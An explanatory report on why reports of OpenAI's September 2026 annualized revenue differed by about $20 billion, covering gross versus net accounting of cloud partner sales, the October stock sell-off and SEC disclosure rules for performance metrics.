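OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The lower annualized figure, reported as "approaching" $50 billion, is close to that pace, while the higher one is far above it. The higher figure therefore did not describe revenue as OpenAI records it. The quarterly result cannot show how much customers spent through cloud partners, because OpenAI leaves most of that money out of its revenue.

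The calculation gives annualized revenue of about $38 billion for mid-August, which roughly matches the $40 billion reported that month minus the old Azure revenue.

鲍's account may have the wrong date for one figure. It cites OpenAI's latest documents as putting annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, in contrast to the roughly $40 billion in earlier reports. That would mean revenue grew only about 6% in July, from $28 billion at the end of June, which is far less than Brockman said. It would then have had to grow 29% a month in August and September to reach $50 billion. The $30 billion figure makes more sense for the beginning of July than for the end.

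鲍 also describes the 77% and 107% as growth over a year, which is certainly wrong for the 77%. That figure covers three months, in which OpenAI added almost $22 billion to its annualized revenue, slightly more than its total at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and had nearly quadrupled by September 2026.

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 77%, while its quarterly revenue grew nearly 50%. The first figure compares sales at the end of September with sales at the end of June. The second compares everything OpenAI sold from July to September with everything it sold from April to June. When growth speeds up during a quarter, the lower sales in its early months hold down the quarterly total, while annualized revenue reflects only sales at the end.

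### Why the gap is both $18 billion and $20 billion

The gap between the higher figure and $50 billion is $18 billion using CNBC's $68 billion, or $20 billion using the $70 billion in most other reports. Wheatley combines the two, writing that annualized revenue was about $20 billion less than earlier reported but giving the earlier figure as $68 billion.

The $68 billion reported by CNBC and the "nearing $70 billion" reported by Axios were probably the same estimate. "Nearing $70 billion" is a fair description of $68 billion, and CNBC's source explained the figure in the same way as Axios. The lower figure of $50 billion is also rounded. If OpenAI told investors $49 billion, for example, the gap from $68 billion would be $19 billion. The higher figure was 36% to 40% above $50 billion.

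Wheatley writes that the $68 billion figure was widely reported "two months ago", which would be August, and links to SiliconANGLE's article of 18 August. But that article covers OpenAI's second-quarter results and does not mention $68 billion.

Other reports from August rule out the earlier date. Bloomberg put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $40 billion that month. A few days later, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion and was more than 50% above OpenAI's. At $68 billion, OpenAI would have been ahead of Anthropic. Wheatley may have confused the two companies' figures, since Anthropic's was close to $68 billion in August.

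The $68 billion figure belongs with the late September reports. Hürriyet Daily News dates the earlier media reports to "late last month" and treats CNBC's $68 billion as the network's version of the same figure. It does not say which day CNBC first used the figure, so 29 September is likely but not certain.

### A lower figure without a fall in sales

OpenAI's sales did not fall between the two reports, which gave different figures for the same month. Some of the wording on 8 October made it sound as if they had. Reuters called the new figure "a drop from what it signaled earlier", and Hürriyet Daily News wrote that OpenAI was bringing in about $20 billion less than investors had been led to believe.

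OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from just over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $50 billion at the end of September, even though the August figure included the old Azure revenue. The difference between the $50 billion and the $70 billion does not show a decline, because the $50 billion is a net figure and reporters now described the $70 billion as gross.

The change was also not a restatement, which is a company's formal correction of financial statements it has already issued. OpenAI had issued none for the third quarter, which had ended eight days earlier, and as a private company it has no duty to publish its accounts regularly. The $70 billion figure had appeared in the press and, according to Reuters, at an investor event, so replacing it did not change OpenAI's accounts.

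An investor who thought the $70 billion was annualized revenue calculated by OpenAI's usual method would have expected sales of about $5.8 billion a month, but the company was recording about $4.2 billion. According to 鲍, the Financial Times wrote that a gap this large was likely to hurt optimism about growth in demand for AI.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI said almost nothing in public. It did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on 8 October, and 鲍 reports that it declined to comment on the figures. It also declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast is easy to confuse with the higher figure, which is also $70 billion but is for September.

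According to Dina, The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. This could mean that the company did not correct the September reports when they appeared, or that it chose not to challenge them when a reporter asked in October. It did not endorse them in either case. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that the $70 billion had not come from OpenAI, but the source was not speaking publicly for the company.

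On 10 November, OpenAI confirmed the lower figure on the record when Friar put annualized revenue at about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

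## Where the higher figure came from

Reporters disagree about who produced the higher figure and how. Reuters attributed it to OpenAI, the Financial Times to OpenAI's investors, and The Information to a single investor. Axios and CNBC described it as a gross-up. All five relied on unnamed sources, and none published the calculation.

| Outlet | Who produced the figure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | OpenAI, which indicated it at an investor event | Comparison with Anthropic |
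| Axios | Not stated | Gross-up to match Anthropic's method |
| CNBC | Not stated | Gross revenue from partnerships included |
| Financial Times | OpenAI's own investors | Comparison with Anthropic |
| CNN | Not OpenAI | – |
| The Information | One investor | Estimate made after Friar described OpenAI's growth |

### OpenAI or its investors

Reuters linked the higher figure to OpenAI most directly, but cautiously. In the story that KSL carried, Reuters wrote that OpenAI "told" investors the lower figure and only "indicated" the higher one. Reuters cited earlier reporting by itself and other media for the higher figure, so it is unclear whether the person who spoke to it on 8 October confirmed that figure.

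The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the $70 billion to OpenAI. Its wording is so close to Reuters' that it probably repeats the same claim without adding evidence.

According to Dina, the Financial Times gave the opposite account, tracing the $70 billion to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. CNN's source, who was familiar with the documents, also said the figure had not come from OpenAI. The two reports may not be independent, since the Financial Times also worked from documents OpenAI had given its backers.

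The Information's account is the most specific. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's communications with investors told the site that the September reports stemmed from one investor's estimate. The investor made the estimate after Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

Mills wrote in Axios that the higher figure drew on information investors had received, but did not identify who supplied it or who grossed up the revenue. CNBC's source said what the figure included but not who had calculated it.

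Some of these people had reasons to prefer one version. OpenAI was negotiating a funding round at the time, so anyone close to the company would want to avoid the impression that it had given investors a figure $20 billion too high. An investor who had passed on a bad estimate would rather attribute it to OpenAI. Axios, CNBC and Reuters had all published the higher figure, which would be incomplete if it was a gross-up but wrong if it was a mistaken estimate. These motives don't show that anyone misled a reporter, but they are a reason not to settle the matter by counting how many outlets reported each version.

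### Which accounts can be true together

The Financial Times, CNN and The Information can all be right. An estimate by one investor would still have come from OpenAI's investors rather than from OpenAI. The Financial Times's plural "attempts" also fits, because several investors could have tried the comparison before one result reached the press.

Based on the Axios and CNBC accounts, the higher figure could have come from either OpenAI or an investor. OpenAI could have given investors a gross figure, or sales data from which they calculated one.

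Reuters and CNN contradict each other only if OpenAI itself stated a figure near $70 billion. OpenAI may instead have given investors a growth rate, from which one of them calculated the figure. Friar could have described the company's growth at the "separate event" in the Reuters story, and investors could then have repeated the result as something OpenAI had indicated. No outlet has reported this sequence, but it would explain the Reuters wording without making CNN's source wrong.

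The two explanations of the method are harder to combine. A gross-up depends on partner sales, while the estimate described by The Information seems to start from a growth rate, which doesn't involve partners or Anthropic. An investor could have used both by applying the 70% growth to an earlier figure that already included partner sales, but neither Axios nor The Information described such a calculation.

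### Friar's growth statement

Converting Friar's 70% growth rate into dollars required knowing OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of June, when the period began, and no outlet had published that figure. The most recent published figure was $40 billion, for mid-August.

The timing suggests that Friar's 70% was provisional. Mills published the first Axios story on the morning of 29 September, New York time, more than a day before the quarter ended. If the investor's estimate was behind that story, Friar must have spoken before the end of September and projected the last days of the month. This would explain why OpenAI later gave investors a slightly higher growth rate of 77%.

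The growth rates in the first Axios story probably came from OpenAI's ordinary accounts, even though the $70 billion figure did not. The rates, more than 70% overall and more than 100% for business revenue, match those that OpenAI later gave with the lower figure. If the higher figure and both growth rates had been gross, business revenue would have included sales through partners. It could then have doubled only if partner sales had also roughly doubled. Total revenue would then have grown by a little over 80%, which it would be odd to describe as "more than 70%".

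Someone therefore seems to have combined net growth rates with a total calculated differently. An investor may have multiplied the wrong starting figure by 1.7, or a source may have given Axios a grossed-up total along with OpenAI's ordinary growth rates.

### Testing the growth explanation

The calculations in the rest of this section start from reported figures, but the results do not come from the news reports. The simplest applies Friar's growth rate to the August figure: $40 billion times 1.7 is $68 billion, the number CNBC reported. The August reports put annualized revenue at "more than" $40 billion, so a starting point of $41 billion is just as reasonable and gives almost $70 billion, the figure Axios reported.

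This calculation would be a mistake because it applies a full quarter's growth to a figure from the middle of the quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by roughly 40% between the end of June and mid-August, so the investor would have counted those six weeks of growth twice. From mid-August to the end of September, annualized revenue grew only about 25%, from $40 billion to $50 billion.

The correct starting point is annualized revenue at the end of June, which was about $28 billion if the lower figure is right ($50 billion divided by 1.77). Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, multiplied by four, gives $26.8 billion. That is an average for the quarter, and sales were rising, so the end-of-June figure should be a little higher, which agrees well with $28 billion.

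| Starting point | Amount | After 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue times four | $26.8 billion | $45.6 billion |
| End of June, calculated from the lower figure | $28.2 billion | $48 billion |
| Mid-August, as reported | $40 billion | $68 billion |

Friar's statement is consistent with the lower figure, but gives the higher one if it is applied to the wrong date.

By OpenAI's own method of counting, its annualized revenue cannot have been $40 billion at the end of June. That would put June's sales at about $3.3 billion, leaving only $3.4 billion of the quarter's revenue for April and May, or $1.7 billion a month. But OpenAI was already selling about $2 billion a month in mid-April.

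The match with $68 billion suggests but does not prove that the investor made this mistake. Dina does not report what starting figure the investor used. The inputs are also imprecise, and a starting point between $40 billion and $42 billion with growth between 70% and 77% gives results from $68 billion to $74 billion. It is also easier to find a calculation that fits when the answer is already known.

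There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Anyone who had seen OpenAI's second-quarter results could have noticed that $40 billion was too high for June, and an investor in the company may well have seen them. The supposed mistake also doesn't involve Anthropic, although Reuters, the Financial Times, Axios and CNBC all reported that the higher figure came from an attempt to compare the two companies. Their sources may overlap, but it would be strange for all of them to invent the same purpose.

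The investor may have thought the August figure was better for a comparison with Anthropic. It included the old Azure revenue, but only OpenAI's 20% share of it, so the $40 billion was still not a gross figure.

### How large a gross-up would have to be

If customers spend an amount *G* on OpenAI's models through cloud partners, and OpenAI records a fraction *k* of it as revenue, then OpenAI's net figure includes *kG*. A gross figure includes all of *G*. The gross-up therefore adds the difference:

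gap = (1 − *k*) × *G*

The partner sales needed for a given gap equal the gap divided by (1 − *k*). The table shows the result for several values of *k*, with all amounts annualized.

| Fraction that OpenAI records (*k*) | Partner sales for an $18 billion gap | Partner sales for a $20 billion gap | Already in OpenAI's revenue, for the $18 billion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | $112.5 billion | $125 billion | $94.5 billion |
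| 50% | $36 billion | $40 billion | $18 billion |
| 20% | $22.5 billion | $25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 0% | $18 billion | $20 billion | None |

The top row uses Anthropic's terms, under which cloud partners keep about 16% of each sale. This scenario is impossible for OpenAI because customers would be spending more on its models through partners than Microsoft earns from all of Azure, which recently passed $100 billion a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). OpenAI would also be recording $94.5 billion from these sales alone, almost twice its total of $50 billion.

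Even if all of OpenAI's revenue came through partners, *k* could be at most about 74% (50 divided by 68). The real limit is much lower, because OpenAI sells most of its ChatGPT subscriptions directly. If partners brought in a quarter of its revenue, for example, *k* could be at most about 41%. A gross-up can therefore explain the gap only if OpenAI records little or none of what customers pay its partners.

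The known contract terms meet this condition. Microsoft has paid OpenAI no revenue share since the April agreement, so *k* for sales on Azure is now zero, down from 20%. The terms with Amazon and Google are not public. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) stated that OpenAI records only the cut it receives from cloud platforms, but did not give the size of that cut.

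### Whether partner sales were large enough

With *k* at zero, customers would have had to spend $18 billion to $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners. Most available estimates of Azure sales are far lower. Stocktwits' *Microsoft’s OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years*, which relays figures from The Information, puts Microsoft's revenue from selling these models on Azure at $1.5 billion in 2025. If Azure accounted for the whole annualized gap of $18 billion, Microsoft would have had to sell $1.5 billion in September 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

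Growth since 2025 explains only part of the $18 billion gap. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was 3.8 times its revenue for 2025. If Azure sales had grown by the same factor, they would have reached about $5.7 billion, less than a third of the gap. They may have grown more slowly, since OpenAI was competing with Microsoft for the same customers. The Information reported that, over three years, businesses had bought more access to the models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft.

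OpenAI's 20% share of the $1.5 billion in Azure sales would have been only $300 million in 2025. Unless those sales grew very quickly, the August figure of $40 billion probably included well under $2 billion of old Azure revenue.

Microsoft's accounts provide a rough upper limit. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At quotes a company filing that shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. It also quotes an estimate of about $34 billion for Microsoft's entire AI business. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* cites Bloomberg's estimate that OpenAI probably provided around 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, which implies the same total. That leaves about $10 billion for everything else, including OpenAI models sold on Azure and the Copilot assistants in Microsoft's office and programming software.

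Copilot probably accounted for more than half of that $10 billion. According to Stocktwits, products such as Copilot were Microsoft's second-largest source of revenue related to OpenAI, behind renting servers to OpenAI. If that order still held in the year to June 2026, Azure sales of OpenAI's models came to less than $5 billion. Sales could have been running at a higher rate late in that year and in September, but they would have had to grow very quickly to reach $18 billion.

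The best evidence for a gross-up is an April estimate by one of Albergotti's sources, which implied partner sales of as much as $10 billion a year. OpenAI's own annualized revenue roughly doubled between April and September, from about $25 billion to $50 billion. If partner sales also doubled, they reached as much as $20 billion, and OpenAI recorded none of the Azure part after the new agreement. The gross-up would then be as much as $20 billion, close to the $18 billion gap.

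This result depends on one person's upper estimate, and the $10 billion is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's accounts. It would mean that Azure sales of OpenAI's models in April had about the same annualized rate as all of Microsoft's AI sales to customers other than OpenAI. Albergotti's source may have included Copilot or other Microsoft products that use OpenAI's models, or may have overestimated. The Information's figures are probably more reliable because its reporters used OpenAI's private financial documents and company filings as well as unnamed sources.

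Amazon could have supplied some of the missing sales. If Azure contributed $5.7 billion, Amazon and Google would have had to contribute about $12 billion, or $1 billion a month. Nearly all would have come from Amazon, which began selling OpenAI's models in June at the earliest. Anthropic's results show that sales of this size are possible. If Amazon and Google still brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as they did in 2025, customers of the two companies were spending about $1.8 billion a month on Claude. But Anthropic had been selling through both companies for much longer, and OpenAI would have had to reach more than half that amount in about four months. If Amazon pays OpenAI a share of each sale, OpenAI already counts that share in its $50 billion, so Amazon's sales would have had to be even higher.

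A correct gross-up in September therefore probably came to well under $18 billion. An outside investor may still have attempted one, but would have had to guess how much customers paid Microsoft and Amazon, and could have guessed too high. 董 writes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, citing a Bloomberg report of 10 October, that investors had tried to put the two companies' figures on the same basis but did not have enough information to convert them accurately. This fits the Financial Times' account of investors making their own comparison better than it fits the idea that OpenAI gave them a finished gross figure.

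Even an accurate gross-up would not have made OpenAI's revenue fully comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic keeps about $84 of every $100 that customers spend on Claude through a cloud partner, while OpenAI has received nothing since April from sales of its models through Azure. Counting all of that spending as revenue shows how much customers spend on each company's models, but it greatly overstates what OpenAI earns from the Azure sales.

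### What third-quarter revenue rules out

Third-quarter revenue fitted the lower figure in a rough monthly calculation, and it also allows a more exact check. If annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from *A* to *B* over the quarter, its average is (*B* − *A*) divided by the natural logarithm of *B*/*A*. The quarter's revenue is one-fourth of that average.

| | Start of quarter | End of quarter | Average | Calculated quarterly revenue |
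|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower figure | $28 billion | $50 billion | $38 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Higher figure | $40 billion | $68 billion | $53 billion | $13.2 billion |

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts actual revenue for the quarter at $10 billion. The lower figure is close to that, while the higher one is about $3 billion too high.

This confirms that the higher figure was not net revenue, but it does not show whether it was gross revenue or a mistaken estimate, because OpenAI would have recorded $10 billion in either case. If the $68 billion was an accurate gross figure that had grown 70% since June, customers paid cloud partners about $3.7 billion during the quarter, which OpenAI did not record as revenue. If the $68 billion came from multiplying the August figure by 1.7, there was no additional $3.7 billion.

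The growth calculation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. If $68 billion were an accurate gross figure after 70% growth, the starting figure at the end of June would also have been $40 billion, made up of $28 billion in OpenAI's own revenue and $12 billion in partner sales that it did not record. To tell the explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how much customers paid Microsoft, Amazon and Google for OpenAI's models in September, or see the investor's calculation.

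## How markets and investors responded in October 2026

Technology shares fell on 8 October, and fell faster after the Financial Times reported the lower figure. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, lost 1.25% on what Wheatley calls its worst day since mid-August. The S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, lost 0.5%. Shares in companies that supply AI data centers fell much more.

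### The fall on 8 October

The closing figures below come from Wheatley, 鲍, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*.

| Company or index | What it sells or measures | Change on 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centers | −13% |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centers | −9.6% |
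| CoreWeave | Computing capacity, including to OpenAI | −8% |
| Oracle | Computing capacity, including to OpenAI | −5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | −5.3% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −4.8% |
| AMD and Broadcom | Chips | About −4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −2.9% |
| Technology sector of the S&P 500 | Technology companies in the index | −1.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Mostly technology companies | −1.25% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.5% |
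| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | +0.1% |

The report on OpenAI can't explain the whole fall, because the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 had already opened lower that morning. Wheatley doesn't give their levels just before the report, so it's unknown exactly how much of the fall the report caused. Investors were also worried about yields on US government bonds, which were close to their highest in years, making shares less attractive, and about US crude oil, which rose 3.6% after reports that the Trump administration was considering large-scale military operations against Iran.

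Those worries eased early in the afternoon, when President Trump posted that the US would not attack Iran before the midterm elections. Oil came off its highs, and bond yields ended the day lower. Both changes should have helped shares, but Xinhua describes late-day declines in Nvidia, Micron and Intel. The OpenAI report is the best explanation for those declines.

The losses were also concentrated in technology. If the sector makes up about a third of the S&P 500, its 1.8% fall took about 0.6% off the index, which is more than the index's total decline. The other two-thirds must have risen by about 0.2% on average. The report therefore probably caused much of the fall in AI shares, but at most a modest part of any wider weakness.

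Some of the largest losses were at companies with no well-known OpenAI contract, such as Applied Optoelectronics and Coherent. Investors seem to have sold anything that depends on data center construction, without working out how much business each company does with OpenAI.

### The rebound on 9 October

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each rose 0.6% the next day, to 7,811 and 27,366, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Climb a Wall of Worry Ahead of Earnings Season*. The S&P 500 regained more than the 36 points it had lost on 8 October, and the Nasdaq regained 173 of the 345 points it had lost.

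Most of the rebound had little to do with OpenAI. Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026) attributes much of it to the health insurer Humana, which rose 11.6% on news about its quality ratings, and to owners of cell towers, which rose after SpaceX announced a purchase of radio spectrum. The technology sector gained only 0.4%, and chipmakers fell again, according to TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs*.

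Larger falls followed later in the month. The Nasdaq lost 1.9% on 14 October, when a report showed that inflation had accelerated, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). It lost 2.6% on 22 October, in what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) calls "the latest shudder for AI stocks". Doubts about OpenAI's revenue may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much because inflation and bond yields also weighed on shares.

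### Why Oracle's shares depend on OpenAI's sales

On 30 November 2025, Oracle had $523 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet recognized as revenue, according to Asianet Newsable, and OpenAI accounted for 57% of that. The total was about nine times Oracle's revenue for the previous four quarters, which implies revenue of about $58 billion. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years. Spread evenly, it would bring in $60 billion a year and roughly double Oracle's sales.

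Oracle has to spend much of the money before OpenAI pays. Roytburg reports that in February Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion in 2026, through borrowing and share sales, to build data center capacity for its cloud customers. If OpenAI paid late or wanted less capacity, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other customers for the data centers, perhaps at lower prices.

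OpenAI can pay Oracle out of its revenue or out of money from investors. The contract averages $60 billion a year. Revenue of $70 billion a year would cover that and leave $10 billion for everything else, while revenue of $50 billion would leave OpenAI $10 billion short before it paid its staff, its other suppliers or Microsoft's 20%. The actual payments probably start well below $60 billion and rise as Oracle opens data centers, so OpenAI has time to increase its revenue. To reach the $280 billion of revenue it projected for 2030, its annualized revenue would have to rise by about 58% a year from $50 billion, compared with about 45% from $70 billion.

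If the higher figure was a gross-up, it included $18 billion to $20 billion that cloud partners kept and that was never available to pay Oracle. Anyone who had used that figure to judge whether OpenAI could meet its commitments would have had good reason to lower their estimate on 8 October.

A small change in how much investors expect OpenAI to pay can change Oracle's expected sales by billions of dollars. For example, if investors had expected OpenAI to pay a hypothetical 90% of the $300 billion and now expected 85%, Oracle's expected sales would fall by $15 billion even though it had not lost an order.

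OpenAI already depended on money from investors as well as revenue. It closed a $122 billion funding round in March, but was to receive the money in stages. Where's Your Ed At's *The OpenAI Bubble*, written before the October reports, argues that OpenAI could afford its bills only because of that round, of which it had received at least $50 billion. Disappointing revenue leaves OpenAI needing more from investors, who may then want to pay less for its shares. Oracle's shareholders had been nervous about this risk since February, and the report of missed targets in April had caused a similar sell-off.

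The effect reaches chipmakers through the cloud companies, which buy chips to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Nvidia has told its shareholders that one AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue in this way, and Where's Your Ed At identifies the company as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia is also exposed more directly, through a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data center campus that OpenAI plans in Ohio, down from the roughly $250 billion it had considered. Even so, Nvidia's shares fell only about half as much as Oracle's on 8 October, as Nvidia has a wider range of customers.

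### The funding talks and the year-end forecast

When the lower figure came out, OpenAI was negotiating a new private funding round that could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Hürriyet Daily News. That would be 64% above its $852 billion valuation from earlier in the year. 鲍 puts the amount OpenAI planned to raise at about $30 billion and says the terms were not final.

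Friar had said the week before that OpenAI was well capitalized. But while the company stayed private, it depended mainly on private investors for new money. According to 鲍, Altman had said in September that it was not a wise time to list.

Investors often compare young companies by dividing their valuation by their annualized revenue. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI's ratio is 20 with the higher revenue figure and 28 with the lower one. The table adds two comparisons. One uses OpenAI's annualized revenue of $25 billion at the end of February, and the other uses the valuation of up to $2 trillion that 鲍 says outsiders expected for Anthropic.

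| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the March round | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| OpenAI in October, higher figure | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | 20 |
| OpenAI in October, lower figure | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| Anthropic, expected at its listing | Up to $2 trillion | $65 billion | 31 |

OpenAI looked much cheaper than Anthropic per dollar of sales when investors used the higher revenue figure, but most of that discount disappeared with the lower one. Using the lower figure, an investor willing to pay at most 20 times annualized revenue would have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, $400 billion below the price under discussion. That price was 28 times the lower figure, which was not unusually high for OpenAI, because its investors had paid more per dollar of sales in March.

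The comparison with Anthropic is approximate. Under net reporting, Anthropic's ratio would be about 33, so OpenAI would look somewhat cheaper. But the $65 billion figure is from July, and if Anthropic's sales kept growing, a September figure would lower its ratio.

It is unclear which revenue figure the investors in the talks had in mind. The press had reported the $1.4 trillion valuation by 1 October, when the higher figure was the only one reported for September. But OpenAI gave its backers documents with the lower figure, and the Financial Times still reported the same valuation on 8 October. The lower figure probably surprised those investors less than it surprised shareholders in Oracle or Nvidia, who had only the press reports.

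According to Dina, OpenAI gave investors in these talks the year-end forecast of $70 billion or more that Bloomberg reported on 9 October. People familiar with the matter said the enterprise business would provide most of the growth. If OpenAI met the forecast, the ratio at $1.4 trillion would fall back to 20, so an investor paying 28 times September's figure was in effect paying in advance for three months of growth.

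The forecast implied that growth in OpenAI's annualized revenue would slow. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months takes growth of 40%, or about 12% a month, compared with about 21% a month in the third quarter. OpenAI needed to add about $20 billion, slightly less than it had added between July and September.

Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, interprets the forecast as an attempt to calm investors. The timing supports this, since the news came out a day after the sell-off. But companies ordinarily show investors forecasts in a funding round, and OpenAI may have prepared this one before the Financial Times story. Either way, OpenAI was trying to sell shares, so it had an interest in presenting an optimistic number. The news came out before US markets opened on 9 October and may have helped technology futures, which were rising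 that morning according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

### Accounting difference or overstated demand

Commentators disagreed about whether the gap mattered beyond the accounting. Karee Venema, Kiplinger's senior investing editor, wrote that $50 billion "still represents impressive growth from 2025" and attributed the sell-off to investors' existing fears of a slowdown in AI spending. On this view, only the accounting differed, and OpenAI was growing as fast as before.

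鲍 was more pessimistic, arguing in the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn that the gap weakened the central argument for the industry's enormous capital spending, which is that customers want as much AI as companies can supply. 鲍 added that the gap had appeared while the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to bill many customers, was still falling. Companies have planned data centers on the assumption that revenue will grow quickly, so they could end up with too much capacity if it doesn't.

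Adam Crisafulli, who writes the market newsletter Vital Knowledge, also wrote that the difference between gross and net accounting was not the main issue for AI, and that independent AI labs were increasingly unattractive. But he blamed the sell-off on "extreme positioning imbalances", meaning that too many investors had made the same bet on AI shares. If he is right, other bad news could have set off the selling just as easily as the OpenAI report did, and the size of the fall is weak evidence about OpenAI.

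Those who take Venema's view have a good answer to 鲍 on spending plans. The higher figure was published on 29 September, only nine days before the Financial Times report, and Oracle had signed its contract with OpenAI by November 2025, so no one planned those data centers because of that figure. Falling prices can also support the opposite conclusion. If OpenAI's prices fell by about a quarter during the third quarter, as prices for leading US models had by mid-August, customers who pay by use would have had to more than double their use for revenue from them to rise 77%.

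Skeptics replied that fast growth might still not be fast enough. OpenAI made its commitments assuming that revenue would keep growing steeply for years, and it now had to achieve that growth from a base of $50 billion. Calling the gap an accounting difference doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI can't pay Oracle with money that Microsoft keeps.

Much of the disagreement is about where the higher figure came from. It probably overstated demand, because partner sales seem to have been too small to account for the $18 billion gap. If the figure had accurately included partners' share of sales, demand would have been as strong as investors had thought, and they would have overestimated only the part that OpenAI keeps.

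That supports 鲍's view of the direction of the error, but not the larger claim that demand for AI was weak, because OpenAI's annualized revenue had still nearly quadrupled in about a year.

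## What company prospectuses must disclose about revenue

As a private company, OpenAI decides which revenue figures to give investors, how to calculate them and whether to publish them. It would lose much of that freedom if it sold shares to the public, because it would have to publish a prospectus with audited accounts and explain how it records revenue. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, gives the kind of detail about sales through cloud partners that OpenAI has kept private.

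### Audited accounts and a stated revenue policy

A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, and the prospectus makes up most of it. The company can submit a confidential draft first. SEC staff send questions and often ask for changes. The company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

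The prospectus of a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic normally contains three years of independently audited income statements, though results for more recent quarters can be unaudited. In the notes to the accounts, the company must explain how it recognizes revenue, including any sales it makes as an agent, and give the revenue from each customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total. Investors can therefore see whether the company reports partner sales gross or net. For OpenAI, this is known mainly from leaks and unnamed sources.

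Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

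The audit covers recognized revenue but not annualized revenue, which GAAP does not define. The SEC deals with measures of that kind separately.

### The 2020 guidance on performance metrics

In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on "key performance indicators and metrics", such as the number of active users or a shop's sales per square foot. The SEC (2020) published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 February. The guidance applies to management's discussion and analysis, the part of a prospectus or annual report in which managers explain the company's results.

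According to the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis*, a company that uses a metric should generally give:

- a clear definition of the metric and how the company calculates it
- the reason it is useful to investors
- how managers use it to run or monitor the business.

The company should also consider whether investors need to know about the estimates or assumptions behind the figure. If it changes how it calculates the figure, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affects the new figure and earlier ones. If the change is large enough, the company may have to recalculate the earlier figures.

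OpenAI's August 2026 figure of $40 billion reportedly included revenue from Azure sales that had stopped around April. If the September figure excluded that revenue, a listed company reporting both figures in its filings would have had to consider disclosing the amount left out, and perhaps a new August figure without it. OpenAI had no such duty because it gave its figures to investors privately.

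The SEC's guidance sets no formula for annualized revenue. A company can multiply one month's revenue by 12 or 28 days' revenue by 13, as long as it tells investors which method it used. Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues MD&A Guidance* (2020) describes the guidance as an interpretation of existing requirements. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) advises companies to check first whether other disclosure rules already cover a metric.

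Other rules do limit gross-ups. In guidance updated in December 2022, SEC staff wrote that a company may mislead investors if it presents revenue gross where GAAP requires net, or the reverse. If OpenAI is an agent for sales on Azure, it would have trouble including grossed-up revenue in a prospectus, even to help investors compare it with Anthropic. It could still publish total customer spending if it didn't call that figure revenue.

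### Figures given privately to investors

A private company that sells shares only to institutions and wealthy individuals does not have to publish accounts regularly or give buyers a fixed set of documents. Investors negotiate for the information they want, but the antifraud rules still apply to what the company tells them.

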